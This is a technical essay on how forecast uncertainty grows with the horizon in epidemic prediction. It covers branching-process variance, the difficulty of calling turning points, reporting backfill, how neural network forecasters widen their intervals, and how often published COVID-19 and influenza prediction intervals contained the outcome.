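Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many people each case infects on average could not predict who will infect whom. A branching process describes this kind of chance. Each case independently produces a random number of secondary cases, with mean R (the reproduction number) and variance $s^2$. Starting from $Z_0$ cases, the mean after n generations of infection is $m_n=Z_0R^n$. The variance, $V_n$, follows from the law of total variance:

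$$V_{n+1}=R^2V_n+s^2m_n$$

The first term carries forward the spread that already exists, and the second adds the new randomness of $m_n$ cases infecting others. Dividing by the squared mean gives the relative variance, which increases by $s^2/(Z_0R^{n+2})$ in each generation. When R is above 1 these increments get smaller and smaller, because new randomness averages out over more and more cases. Adding them up gives

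$$\frac{V_n}{m_n^2}=\frac{s^2(1-R^{-n})}{Z_0R(R-1)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s^2}{Z_0R(R-1)}$$

With R = 1.5, the relative variance reaches 80% of its limit after four generations. Most of the chance variation therefore comes from the first few rounds of infection, and its size depends on how many cases there were at the start. The next table gives the limiting standard deviation as a percentage of the mean for R = 1.5. Secondary cases follow a Poisson distribution in the first column of results and a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.1 in the second, where most people infect nobody and a few infect many.

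| Starting cases | Poisson ($s^2$ = 1.5) | Strong clustering ($s^2$ = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 179% |
| 100 | 14% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 5.7% |

With ten starting cases and strong clustering, the outbreak dies out by chance about half the time. An interval based on a single bell curve doesn't describe these outcomes well on either scale.

The formula uses generations as its unit of time, but surveillance data come by the day or week. Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, set up the branching process in calendar time. In their simplest model, an infectious person causes a Poisson number of infections at each time step, with mean $\beta$, and recovers with probability $\mu$. The formula still works if R becomes the average growth factor per step, $1-\mu+\beta$, and $s^2$ becomes $\mu(1-\mu)+\beta$. For 100 infectious people,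 an average infectious period of three days and 1.5 infections per person, the limit is 19%, compared with 14% in the table, because people also differ in how long they stay infectious.

If R is 1, the relative variance is $ns^2/Z_0$, so the relative standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon, as in a random walk. If R is below 1, it grows faster because there are fewer cases to average over as the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases with R = 0.8 and Poisson transmission, the standard deviation is 27% of the mean after four generations and 50% after eight.

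Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, argue that forecasters who consider only parameter uncertainty drastically underestimate risk. They fitted a branching model to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong and forecast from day 60, with a transmission rate somewhere between 0.38 and 0.83. Including chance in transmission made the forecast uncertainty 1.3 times as large. This increase is modest compared with their claim, and the narrower forecast still contained the eventual outcome. The effect was larger in their simulation of the first weeks of COVID-19 in Britain, where the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths as it did. Penn and colleagues accept that chance matters less if R stays above 1 for long, but consider this rare in real epidemics.

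In their model, chance variation can also outlast the wave that produced it. In one simulated epidemic, the second wave was smaller on average than the first but had a higher variance. Chance in the first wave had left some simulated populations with many more infected people than others when the second began.

Chance has an even larger effect on forecasts of an outbreak's final size. According to *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean unless people stop being infectious about 2.41 times as fast as they infect others, which corresponds to an R below 0.41. The standard deviation therefore exceeds the mean even for many outbreaks that are certain to die out. This threshold matches the branching formula for a single initial case, but with 100 independent initial cases, the standard deviation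 is a tenth as large relative to the mean.

For a country with tens of thousands of cases, chance variation between individual infections therefore explains very little of the width of a good interval. Most of the width has to come from uncertainty about R and from changes that affect everyone at once, such as a cold spell, a school holiday or a new variant, because these do not average out as counts grow.

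### Are larger populations easier to forecast?

Published data agree with the branching result on the effect of size, though not necessarily for the same reason. In *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, White and León (2026) scored each season's data by how much its variation concentrates in a few frequencies, from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a single smooth wave. For COVID-19 admissions in 2022–23, the score ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the whole United States. The hub ensemble's WIS on the log scale, which approximates relative error, was lower for the country (14%) than for Idaho (26%).

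White and León attribute the pattern mainly to aggregation, since reporting noise and the randomness of individual infections both average out in larger populations. The pattern also depends on the choice of data. They calculated the main scores from rolling seven-day sums updated daily, so neighbouring values shared six days of data and were bound to be similar. With one value per week, the relationship between score and population was statistically significant in only one of four combinations of disease and season. It was also weaker for the percentage of emergency visits due to each disease.

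The score is of limited use for setting intervals because it describes a whole season after the fact. It also doesn't depend on the horizon, so it can't be used to work out how quickly an interval should widen. Influenza seasons in California with higher peaks had higher scores, yet forecasters usually do worst during rapid growth and around the peak. A single sharp wave has a simple shape, but that doesn't help forecasters much until they know when it will peak.

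### Turning points

A turning point is when an epidemic switches from growth to decline, or the reverse. Before then, a small range of possible growth rates can be consistent with both continued growth and an imminent peak.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, showed this with Spain's first COVID-19 wave. In their model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. If confinement is strong enough, R falls below 1 and cases peak. If it is slightly too weak, growth slows and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The two curves bend similarly at first, so it is hard to tell from the early slowdown which one the country is following.

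The model fit the data up to March 29, 2020 well and gave only a 26% probability that cases would peak under the existing measures. Its 95% interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around April 18, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on March 30. Castro and colleagues think this may be why cases peaked, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

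Better data would not have removed the problem. When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to noiseless data that they had generated from its own equations, data from the growth phase were still compatible with a wide range of futures. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the interval. The uncertainty in this experiment is about parameters rather than chance in individual infections, but it has the same practical effect.

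The end of the wave was still hard to date after the peak had passed. With data up to May 9, the model's estimates of when confirmed active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months. When cases decline slowly, a small change in the rate can move the date a lot, because the waiting time is inversely proportional to the rate. A fall from 10,000 cases to 1,000 takes 46 weeks at a rate of −0.05 a week and 38 weeks at −0.06.

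Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters can't predict a turning point precisely. That is too general a conclusion to draw from one simple model and one country, but studies of other outbreaks found similar limits. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that a model could detect three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. It also notes that outside knowledge can help. For example, mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the turning point probably came before then.

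### Uncertainty about the present

The most recent weeks, which would reveal a turning point, have the least complete data. Recent counts usually rise as late reports arrive from hospitals and laboratories, a process epidemiologists call backfill. Percentages, such as the share of tests that are positive, can rise or fall because late reports change both the numerator and the denominator. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) found that figures on COVID-19 insurance claims for August 1, 2021 took more than 180 days to settle in most US states.

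The correct interval has some width even at a horizon of zero, because recent counts are often incomplete. If a week's count stands at 100 and counts at this stage are usually between 70% and 90% complete, the final figure will probably be between 111 and 143. On the log scale, this uncertainty about the starting level adds the same variance at every horizon.

Revisions cause larger forecast errors through the growth rate than through the starting level. Suppose 100 cases occur every week, but only 80 of the latest week's have been reported. A forecaster who takes the last two counts at face value sees a 20% weekly fall, and extrapolating it for four more weeks gives 33 cases instead of 100. An interval that allows for incomplete reporting only in the starting level would still be centred on the wrong trend.

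Tang and colleagues' method estimates a distribution for the final figure instead of a single correction. It is trained on past dates whose figures have had time to settle, and predicts each final value from the provisional value at the same age, the size of other recent revisions, the current trend and the day of the week. Waiting longer before treating a figure as final gives more accurate training targets, but they reflect older reporting habits. Tang and colleagues limit the wait to 60 days.

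## Do neural network forecasters widen their intervals correctly with the horizon?

A neural network has no built-in formula for how fast its intervals should widen. The widening depends on how the network forecasts several weeks ahead, and *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main methods. A recursive forecaster has a single model that predicts one step ahead. To forecast h steps ahead, it applies the model h times, feeding each prediction back in as if it were data. A direct forecaster has a separate model for each horizon, so its four-week model predicts the count four weeks from now directly from today's data.

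Many networks instead forecast all horizons at once, with a separate output for each. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) calls this a "multi-step" strategy, but these networks determine their interval widths in much the same way as direct ones.

In a recursive forecast, errors accumulate because a mistake in the first step becomes an input to the second. This is the usual criticism of recursion, and it is a drawback for a point forecast. But an interval has to reflect some accumulation, because chance events in the first week affect the fourth.

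### Where the width comes from

A recursive forecaster can produce its intervals by simulation. It draws next week's count at random from the model's predicted distribution, for example a negative binomial, appends that count to the history, and runs the model again to get a distribution for the week after. With 1,000 simulated paths, the middle 95% of the week-four counts form the interval for that week. The interval widens with the horizon because a path with a high count in week one starts week two from a higher level. If the forecaster feeds back the mean of each distribution instead of a random draw, the week-four interval includes only the noise of the final week.

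A direct forecaster learns its four-week width from the size of four-week errors in the training data. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) gives this as a reason for fitting separate models at 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours. Some direct networks output a mean and a standard deviation, while others output quantiles, which they learn by minimizing the quantile loss. For the 0.975 quantile, each case by which the observation exceeds the quantile adds 0.975 to the loss, and each case by which it falls short adds 0.025. The average loss is lowest when 97.5% of observations fall below the quantile. Adding the losses for both ends of a 95% interval gives the interval score, apart from a constant factor.

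The quantile loss scores each quantile at each horizon separately, so a network can produce quantiles that cross, such as a 0.95 quantile of 210 admissions and a 0.975 quantile of 205. Sorting the quantiles fixes this. Crossing can't happen if all the quantiles come from one distribution, such as a set of simulated paths.

The quantile loss doesn't force a four-week interval to be wider than a three-week one. In ten years of weekly data from one place, only about 13 observations should lie above the 0.975 quantile at each horizon, and most may come from one or two bad winters. The error in estimating that quantile can easily be larger than the real difference between three and four weeks. Sorting the quantiles within each horizon doesn't help, since they may already be in the right order.

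### Simulated paths against direct quantiles

*Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) compared recursive and direct forecasting on weekly counts of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures. Huang's recursive network outputs the mean and dispersion of a negative binomial distribution. It simulates 1,000 paths by drawing random counts for all the prefectures and feeding them back in as inputs. The main competitor was a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Huang trained with the quantile loss to forecast one to four weeks ahead directly.

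Averaged over the four horizons, the recursive network's WIS was 0.6% to 1.0% lower (better). It was also slightly lower at four weeks for every disease, though the difference was statistically significant only for amebiasis. Direct forecasting therefore showed no advantage at the longest horizon, where error accumulation should hurt recursion most. Huang also gave the recursive network direct outputs for each horizon, which did not help.

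Recursion alone does not explain the good result. DeepAR, another recursive network with negative binomial outputs, had a WIS 5% to 11% higher than Huang's network, though DeepAR did not use data from neighbouring prefectures. Huang ran simple versions of the competing networks with default settings, so other versions might do better.

For individual prefectures, the recursive network's intervals covered at least their nominal level when averaged over the four horizons, partly because the counts are small whole numbers. For national totals, however, the 95% intervals covered only 81% to 92% of weeks. The simulation carries uncertainty forward in time, but it draws each prefecture's count independently, given the past. It therefore leaves out uncertainty that the prefectures share, and high and low draws largely cancel in the total. If the prefectures had equal variances and their errors had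 a correlation of just 0.02, the true standard deviation of the total would be 39% larger than the simulated one, and coverage would fall to about 84%.

### An influenza network whose intervals barely widened

In *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty*, Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023) forecast the percentage of US doctors' visits that were for flu-like illness. They tested three networks on four winters, from 2015/16 to 2018/19, at horizons of 7, 14, 21 and 28 days.

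Morris and colleagues retrained the two direct networks for each horizon. The simple feedforward network's intervals were generally too wide. The recurrent network, which reads the data in order and keeps a running memory, generally produced intervals that were too narrow. Training a separate model for each horizon therefore did not guarantee the right width. At 28 days, the two networks had almost the same average error (0.63 and 0.64 percentage points) and the same CRPS (0.50), but the average log-score penalty was 1.31 for the feedforward network and 1.76 for the overconfident recurrent network.

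The third network was recursive and the most accurate from 14 days onwards. Its average error rose by 70%, from 0.31 percentage points at 14 days to 0.53 at 28 days, but its intervals widened only slightly. Morris and colleagues warned that it might underestimate uncertainty at long horizons because it had no information about which horizon it was forecasting. But a recursive forecaster does not need this information if each step adds the right amount of uncertainty, as in a simulated random walk, where the intervals widen correctly without it.

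Morris later looked for the cause in the network's forecasting loop. Leaving aside the web-search data, the loop works as follows:

1. The recurrent layer reads the past 56 days of data and stores a summary of them.
2. The final layer has a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a single value. The network draws one set of weights at random.
3. Using those weights, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next day.
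4. It feeds the mean back in as the next day's data, draws a new set of weights, and repeats the process until it reaches the horizon.

The forecaster runs the whole loop many times. The variance of the final means measures parameter uncertainty, and the average of the final squared standard deviations measures the noise in the data. The forecast variance is the sum of the two.

The loop limits how much the intervals widen in two ways. Redrawing the weights each day lets their errors partly cancel, and feeding back mean predictions discards the noise from every day but the last. Morris's later analysis describes the network as feeding back means throughout, but the 2023 article describes it as feeding back random draws during the first 14 days, when it can still use real search data.

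### Drawing the weights once or every day

Morris used a toy model to illustrate the effect of redrawing weights. A quantity starts at zero and rises each day by an unknown drift. The forecaster's distribution for the drift has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and there is no other noise. After 100 days, the quantity's expected value is 100.

If the forecaster draws a new drift each day, the errors add up as in a random walk, and the standard deviation after h days is

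$$0.1\sqrt{h}$$

which gives 1.0 after 100 days and a 95% interval of about 98 to 102. (The thesis prints this formula with the 0.1 inside the square root, which would give 3.2.) If the forecaster draws one drift and keeps it for the whole path, the standard deviation is 0.1h. After 100 days it is 10, and the interval runs from about 80 to 120.

Drawing the drift once is correct for parameter uncertainty, because the drift has a single true value that the forecaster does not know. If the drift changed at random from day to day, it would be correct to draw it every day, but this variation is process noise, and the forecaster would have to estimate its size separately.

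Forecast errors caused by an uncertain parameter can also grow faster than in proportion to the horizon, as they do in case counts when the growth rate is uncertain. Green and colleagues show that recursion multiplies the variance from parameter uncertainty by a factor that depends on how sensitive the h-step forecast is to each parameter.

Redrawing the weights can't fully explain why the influenza network's intervals barely widened, because a spread that grows with the square root of the horizon would still double between 7 and 28 days. Real search data were available for the first 14 days, which should have kept early uncertainty flat. The fixed noise from the final day would also have hidden some of the growth in parameter uncertainty. The network may also have tended to return to a typical seasonal curve, which would shrink early differences between paths.

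### The redesigned network

Morris redesigned the network to draw its weights once per path and gave the recurrent layer random weights too. Morris also used three draws per training step, because with only one, the network's estimate of the data noise shrank to zero.

The redesigned network's intervals widened with the horizon. The standard deviation from parameter uncertainty was roughly constant up to 14 days, while real search data were available, and then rose linearly, increasing overall from about 0.4 to 0.95 percentage points. The standard deviation for data noise was between about 0.075 and 0.15.

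Morris measured calibration error as the area between a plot of empirical coverage against nominal level and the diagonal line of perfect calibration. The average was 0.06 for the redesigned network, 0.07 for the original and 0.09 for Dante, an established statistical model. The improvement over the original was small and measured over four winters, and the original's average forecast error was about 8% lower. The redesign combined three changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new way of drawing weights contributed.

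The redesigned network was still poorly calibrated at 21 and 28 days in 2017/18, the hardest of the four winters to forecast. Its estimate of data noise fell after day 14, when it had to start predicting the search data, even though the forecast was becoming harder. Morris attributes this drop to the predicted searches resembling the training data more than the real searches did.

### Does noise in the data grow with the horizon?

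Morris kept feeding predicted means back into the redesigned network on the grounds that data noise does not depend on the horizon. Morris argues that a forecast for September 30 should have the same data noise whether it is made on September 1 or September 29. That holds for observation noise but not for process noise, because the earlier forecast has four more weeks of chance infections ahead of it.

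Formulas from Green and colleagues separate the two kinds of noise. Suppose the true level follows a random walk with step variance $\sigma_s^2$, and each report adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the forecaster simply predicts that the next reports will equal the latest one, the error variances one and two steps ahead are

$$\sigma_s^2+2\sigma_e^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sigma_s^2+2\sigma_e^2$$

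Observation noise enters twice at both horizons, through the latest report and through the report being forecast. Process noise doubles.

With other settings, the same formulas can give more noise at one step than at two, because the forecaster treats the latest noisy report as exact. The best possible forecast of a series with stable statistical properties can't become more certain as the horizon grows, because forecasting two weeks ahead is like forecasting one week ahead without the latest week of data.

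Morris's network estimated roughly constant data noise in three of the four winters, but this does not support the claim, because a loop that feeds its mean forecasts back in as inputs cannot accumulate noise.

Adding noise to Morris's toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each day's rise also includes an independent shock, with a standard deviation of 0.5, that permanently changes the level. The table compares forecasts 28 days ahead. All of them draw the drift once per path, but some carry every shock forward while others count only the last one.

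| Uncertainty about the drift (SD) | Forecast SD with every shock | Forecast SD with only the last shock | Coverage of the second forecast's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 2.84 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 2.66 | 0.57 | 33% |

When the drift is poorly known, parameter uncertainty widens the interval enough to make up for most of the noise the model leaves out. Once there is enough training data to estimate the drift precisely, the interval becomes far too narrow.

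Something similar may have happened in the redesigned network, where parameter uncertainty accounted for about 97% of the variance. Taken literally, this would mean enough data could remove nearly all the uncertainty about flu a month ahead, which is implausible. Morris chose the settings that control the spread of the weights partly by how well forecasts did on held-out winters, so the spread may have been compensating for process noise that the loop left out.

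### Networks that follow epidemic equations

A physics-informed neural network learns to satisfy a set of equations, in this case those of an epidemic model. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one with a conventional simulation of the same model. In this model, people in 16 age groups move from susceptible to exposed, infectious, and then recovered or dead.

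The network produces one smooth curve for each set of parameters, so its intervals include only parameter uncertainty. The conventional model's intervals also include process noise, because it simulates random infections. Neither model's intervals include observation noise.

Rama and colleagues first tested the neural network and the conventional model on two artificial epidemics, with reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 2.0. Both models gave fairly accurate central forecasts, but the widths of their intervals differed greatly. Over horizons of one to four weeks, the network's 90% intervals covered 55% of observations in the slower epidemic and 32% in the faster one. The conventional model's 90% intervals covered every observation in both epidemics at every horizon, but early in the epidemics their upper ends could reach four to six times the observed count.

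The artificial epidemics contained no process noise, although Rama and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the conventional model's process noise. They solved the equations exactly and then added negative binomial observation noise with k = 100, which has a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean for large counts. Even a forecaster who knew the true curve would need a 90% interval extending about 16% either side of it. The network's intervals were therefore missing observation noise.

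The intervals around the network's parameter estimates were probably also too narrow. The fitting method assumed Poisson noise, whose standard deviation is only 1% of the mean at 10,000 cases, so it treated much of the random scatter as information about the epidemic. Rama and colleagues raise this possibility. In the faster epidemic, the true reproduction number fell just outside the network's 90% interval.

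The excess width of the conventional model's prediction intervals probably came mostly from imprecise parameter estimates. Its range of plausible reproduction numbers was about twice as wide as the network's in the slower epidemic and seven times as wide in the faster one. Chance variation between individual infections mostly averaged out because the artificial epidemics started with 1,000 infected people.

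Both methods did badly on real deaths from London's first COVID-19 wave. Their coverage at the 90% level was as follows:

| Forecaster | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | 50% | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| Conventional simulation | 50% | 41% | 44% | 40% |
| Simple baseline | 83% | 71% | 81% | 80% |

The main problem was structural error, because neither model included the lockdown or other changes in behaviour. Around the peak, both overestimated deaths by a factor of about two at one week ahead and four to seven at three and four weeks. Many of the intervals were centred on the wrong values, even though they were wide.

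The baseline forecasts recursively, starting from the latest count and adding a randomly chosen past weekly change for each week ahead, with rises and falls equally likely. Each week's noise carries into the next week's forecast. Its coverage was almost as high four weeks ahead as one week ahead.

When Rama and colleagues fitted the models to only the latest five weeks of data, the network's overall coverage rose from 39% to 62%, while the conventional model's fell from 44% to 36%. The original fits used all past data but gave recent weeks more weight, whereas the five-week fits weighted every week equally. The changes in coverage could therefore come from the shorter history, the different weighting, or both.

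## How well have published epidemic intervals held up at longer horizons?

Most published epidemic intervals have contained the actual outcome less often than their stated level, even one week ahead, and coverage has usually fallen further at longer horizons. The exceptions help to explain why coverage usually falls.

Some studies check 95% intervals and others 90% intervals, so their coverage figures are hard to compare. One way to compare them is to calculate a miss ratio, which is the share of observations that fell outside the intervals divided by the share expected to fall outside. If a 95% interval covers 85% of observations, it misses 15% of the time instead of 5%, so its miss ratio is 3. A 90% interval with the same coverage has a miss ratio of 1.5.

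Between June 2020 and March 2021, twenty individual models regularly forecast cumulative US COVID-19 deaths one week ahead for nearly every state, with about 2,000 forecasts per model. Even at this shortest horizon, their 95% and 98% intervals typically missed 3 to 10 times as often as they should have, and some did worse. For the 95% intervals, that means coverage of 50% to 85%. Models with narrower intervals were no more accurate than the others. One likely cause of the excess misses is that teams kept revising their models after seeing how well they fitted, whereas textbook formulas for interval width assume that the modeller chose the model before looking at the data.

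### Coverage from one week to four

FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting exercise, has the most complete record by horizon. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals for weekly hospital admissions fell by six percentage points between the one-week and four-week horizons in the first season and by eight in the second. Coverage was also lower at four weeks than at one for 18 of the 23 models in the first season and 14 of the 18 in the second. Teams had little history to learn from because hospitals were not required to report flu admissions until February 2022.

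US forecasts of COVID-19 cases did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021, about 97% for counties. Coverage was worse at four weeks than at one, but also varied greatly over time. When the winter wave began in November 2020, the hub ensemble's 95% intervals covered fewer than half of state and territory case counts even one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 after further failures. In the last set it published, as Omicron spread, most places' case counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

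Forecasts made by people can also be overconfident. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases through a web application, then averaged their answers. The 90% intervals of this crowd forecast covered 55% of case counts at two weeks and 38% at four. The intervals of a renewal model, which projects new infections from recent ones and an estimated reproduction number, widened quickly with the horizon. The model was better calibrated than the crowd but still overconfident.

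The renewal model was better calibrated than the crowd but had a worse WIS. Two weeks ahead, its WIS was 40% worse than that of an ensemble of the hub's other models, while the crowd's was 11% better. The crowd's medians were closer to the observed values, and the WIS penalizes narrow intervals only mildly.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, compared three crowd forecasts with the European hub's ensemble. One crowd forecast came from predictions of cases, one from predictions of the reproduction number, and one combined the two. Two weeks ahead, the 90% intervals for cases covered 62% of observed counts when the forecast was based on the reproduction number, and 69% for each of the other two crowd forecasts and the ensemble. Coverage fell further at longer horizons.

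Prediction intervals for hospital admissions in England held up somewhat better. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) forecast daily admissions for each NHS Trust, an organisation that typically runs one to three hospitals. Two weeks ahead, its ensemble's 90% intervals covered 76% of observations.

New Mexico is the main exception to the decline. In *How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model*, Castro, Shelley and colleagues (2021) converted case forecasts into forecasts of occupied hospital beds. Their statewide 90% intervals covered only 47% of observations in the first week but 88% in the fourth.

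| Target and forecaster | Forecast dates and places | Nominal level | Empirical coverage | Miss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flu admissions 2021–22, FluSight ensemble | 25 weeks, 52 places | 95% | 89%, 86%, 85% and 83% at 1, 2, 3 and 4 weeks | 2.1 rising to 3.3 |
| US flu admissions 2022–23, FluSight ensemble | 34 weeks, 52 places | 95% | 86%, 82%, 79% and 78% at 1, 2, 3 and 4 weeks | 2.8 rising to 4.4 |
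| US COVID-19 cases, hub ensemble | November 2020, states and territories | 95% | Under 50% at 1 week | Over 10 |
| German and Polish COVID-19 cases 2020–21, human crowd | 21 weeks, 2 countries | 90% | 55% at 2 weeks, 38% at 4 | 4.5 rising to 6.2 |
| UK COVID-19 cases 2021, crowds and hub ensemble | 13 weeks, 1 country | 90% | 62% to 69% at 2 weeks | 3.1 to 3.8 |
| English COVID-19 admissions 2020–21, ensemble | 30 weeks, about 128 Trusts | 90% | 76% at 2 weeks | 2.4 |
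| New Mexico COVID-19 beds 2020, statewide | 29 dates, 1 state | 90% | 47%, 80%, 87% and 88% in weeks 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5.3 falling to 1.2 |

The smaller studies provide weak evidence about exact percentages. In the UK, the difference between 62% and 69% is one forecast, 8 hits out of 13 rather than 9. A calibrated forecaster would still get 9 or fewer hits only about 3% of the time if the forecasts were independent, but these were not, because they all came from one summer with one large peak.

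The horizons also differ slightly between studies. In the German, Polish and UK studies, forecasters submitted on a Monday for weeks ending on a Saturday, so the two-week horizon was 12 days and the four-week horizon was 26. In the New Mexico study, each figure pools the daily forecasts within that week.

### Three explanations for falling coverage

Coverage can fall because intervals widen too slowly, because their centres are biased, or because the epidemic changes suddenly and a few bad weeks produce most of the misses. The same forecasts can have more than one of these problems. Forecasters can correct slow widening by making intervals wider at long horizons, and a steady bias by moving the centre. Sudden changes are harder to correct, since intervals wide enough for the bad weeks would be too wide for the rest.

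Comparing coverage at two nominal levels can reveal sudden failures. Suppose errors are normally distributed around the right centre, and every interval is c times its correct width. Coverage is then

$$2\Phi(cz)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, 1.645 for a 90% interval and 0.674 for a 50% interval. Coverage at one level therefore determines c, and with it coverage at every other level.

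New Mexico's first-week forecasts fit this formula well. The 90% intervals covered 47% of observations, which implies that the intervals were 38% of their correct width. At that width, the 50% intervals should have covered 20%, and they covered 22%.

Averaged over the four horizons, the 95% intervals of FluSight's 2022–23 ensemble covered 81% of observations, and its 50% intervals covered 56%. If all the intervals had been too narrow by the same factor, the 50% intervals would have covered only about 35%. Small whole-number counts can inflate the coverage of inner intervals, but probably not by that much everywhere. More likely, the forecasts were good in most weeks and very bad in a few.

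In the worst week of 2022–23, the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the observed admissions in only 29% of places. That week was in late November, when admissions were climbing steeply towards an early December peak. In the worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, coverage was 15%. Coverage reached 100% in other weeks.

Forecasts that cover more of the bad weeks can still score worse overall. Another FluSight entry, UMass-trends_ensemble, had better 95% coverage than the main ensemble in both seasons (97% and 89%). But its 50% intervals were too wide, covering 71% and 63% of observations, and its WIS was about 4% worse in each season.

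Comparing coverage at the 50% and 95% levels cannot distinguish bias from narrowness. If intervals have the correct width but their centres are always one standard deviation too low, the 95% intervals cover 83% of observations and the 50% intervals cover 33%. Intervals with the right centre that are 30% too narrow give almost the same result, 83% and 36%. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check whether the misses fall mostly on one side of the interval.

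### Biased centres

Whether forecasts were too high or too low often depended on the phase of the epidemic. In the UK, Bosse and colleagues found that the crowds and the hub ensemble predicted too few cases as infections rose early in the summer of 2021. They then overshot the July 17 peak and predicted far too many cases for the next three weeks. Such errors partly cancel when averaged over a season, so a forecaster with no average bias can still be biased in nearly all the important weeks.

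Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern across the United States, where teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline. Forecasts of a further increase were most common at the peak, when growth was about to end. Coverage of the 95% intervals was highest when cases were near a low point.

Overly narrow intervals were also part of the problem in the US. The hub's baseline model expects no change from the latest week, so its centre is wrong whenever cases rise or fall. It still scored better than most teams during those phases because its intervals were wider. Lopez and colleagues can therefore show that both bias and overconfidence contributed, but many teams described their methods too briefly to identify which modelling choices were responsible. Forecasters also couldn't have used the phases directly, because Lopez and colleagues assigned them afterwards.

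Forecasts from a dengue model for San Juan, Puerto Rico, were good at one week but biased at four. Bracher and Held (2020), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, predicted weekly cases from a seasonal pattern and a weighted average of recent weeks' counts. They started with 988 weeks of training data, refitted the model each week and tested it over 208 weeks.

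The model's PIT histogram was roughly flat for one-week-ahead forecasts. At four weeks, too many observations fell in the upper part of the forecast distribution. The forecasts were probably too low or had too short an upper tail, since intervals that were simply too narrow would have made the histogram U-shaped. The forecasts also left out parameter uncertainty, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, given the 19 years of training data and good calibration at one week.

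Recursion may be a better explanation, because a small error in the model's one-week rule can grow when the rule is applied four times. A competing direct method did no better than the dengue model at one to three weeks, but had a better log score from four weeks onwards. Bracher and Held suggest this may be because the direct method fits each horizon separately. They also caution that PIT histograms strictly require independent forecasts, and these forecasts were not independent.

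### Intervals that widened too slowly, or caught up

The German and Polish crowd forecast is the clearest example of slow widening. Its intervals became only slightly wider as the horizon lengthened, even though errors grew. The web application may have encouraged this, because its default forecast had the same width at every horizon. Participants could change the default, but their combined intervals were even narrower.

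The crowd also tended to predict too many cases at longer horizons, so slow widening was probably not the only problem. At four weeks, its 50% intervals covered 5% of observations, or 2 out of 42. If the intervals had been centred correctly and were only too narrow, they would have covered about 7, judging by the coverage of the 90% intervals. The difference of five forecasts suggests bias but is too small to measure it.

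New Mexico's intervals had the opposite problem, as they began far too narrow and then caught up. The way Castro and colleagues built the forecast suggests why:

1. The program draws a percentile at random and uses that percentile of the case forecast for all 28 days. If it draws the 90th, cases are high every day.
2. It multiplies cases by a fixed hospitalisation rate to get expected admissions, and draws the actual number at random.
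3. It gives each patient a random length of stay and counts how many beds are occupied each day.
4. After 1,000 repetitions, it multiplies every quantile by a correction factor based on how far the past week's forecasts were off.

The percentile stays the same for the whole path, so high days do not cancel low ones, and uncertainty about cases widens the intervals quickly. But the program treats the hospitalisation rate and the correction factor as exactly known, and errors in these matter as much on the first day as on the last.

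A rough calculation supports this explanation. It assumes that the program left out a source of error that was the same size, in percentage terms, at every horizon, and that this omission caused the whole shortfall in week one. The median forecast's error for occupied beds grew from 17% in the first week to 33% in the fourth, so the omitted error would make up a smaller share of the total each week. Coverage at the 90% level would then rise from 47% in week one to 79%, 84% and 85% in the next three weeks. The observed figures for those three weeks were 80%, 87% and 88%.

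Coverage was therefore good at four weeks because the stated uncertainty better matched the forecast's errors, even though those errors were twice as large as at one week. Coverage was not as good for everything Castro and colleagues forecast. Statewide 90% intervals for ventilators still covered only 82% in the fourth week. For beds in the state's five regions, coverage rose from 54% to 70% in week three and fell back to 60% in week four. Even the good statewide result could be partly luck, because the forecasts overlapped and came from a single autumn.

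### When the next few weeks are partly known

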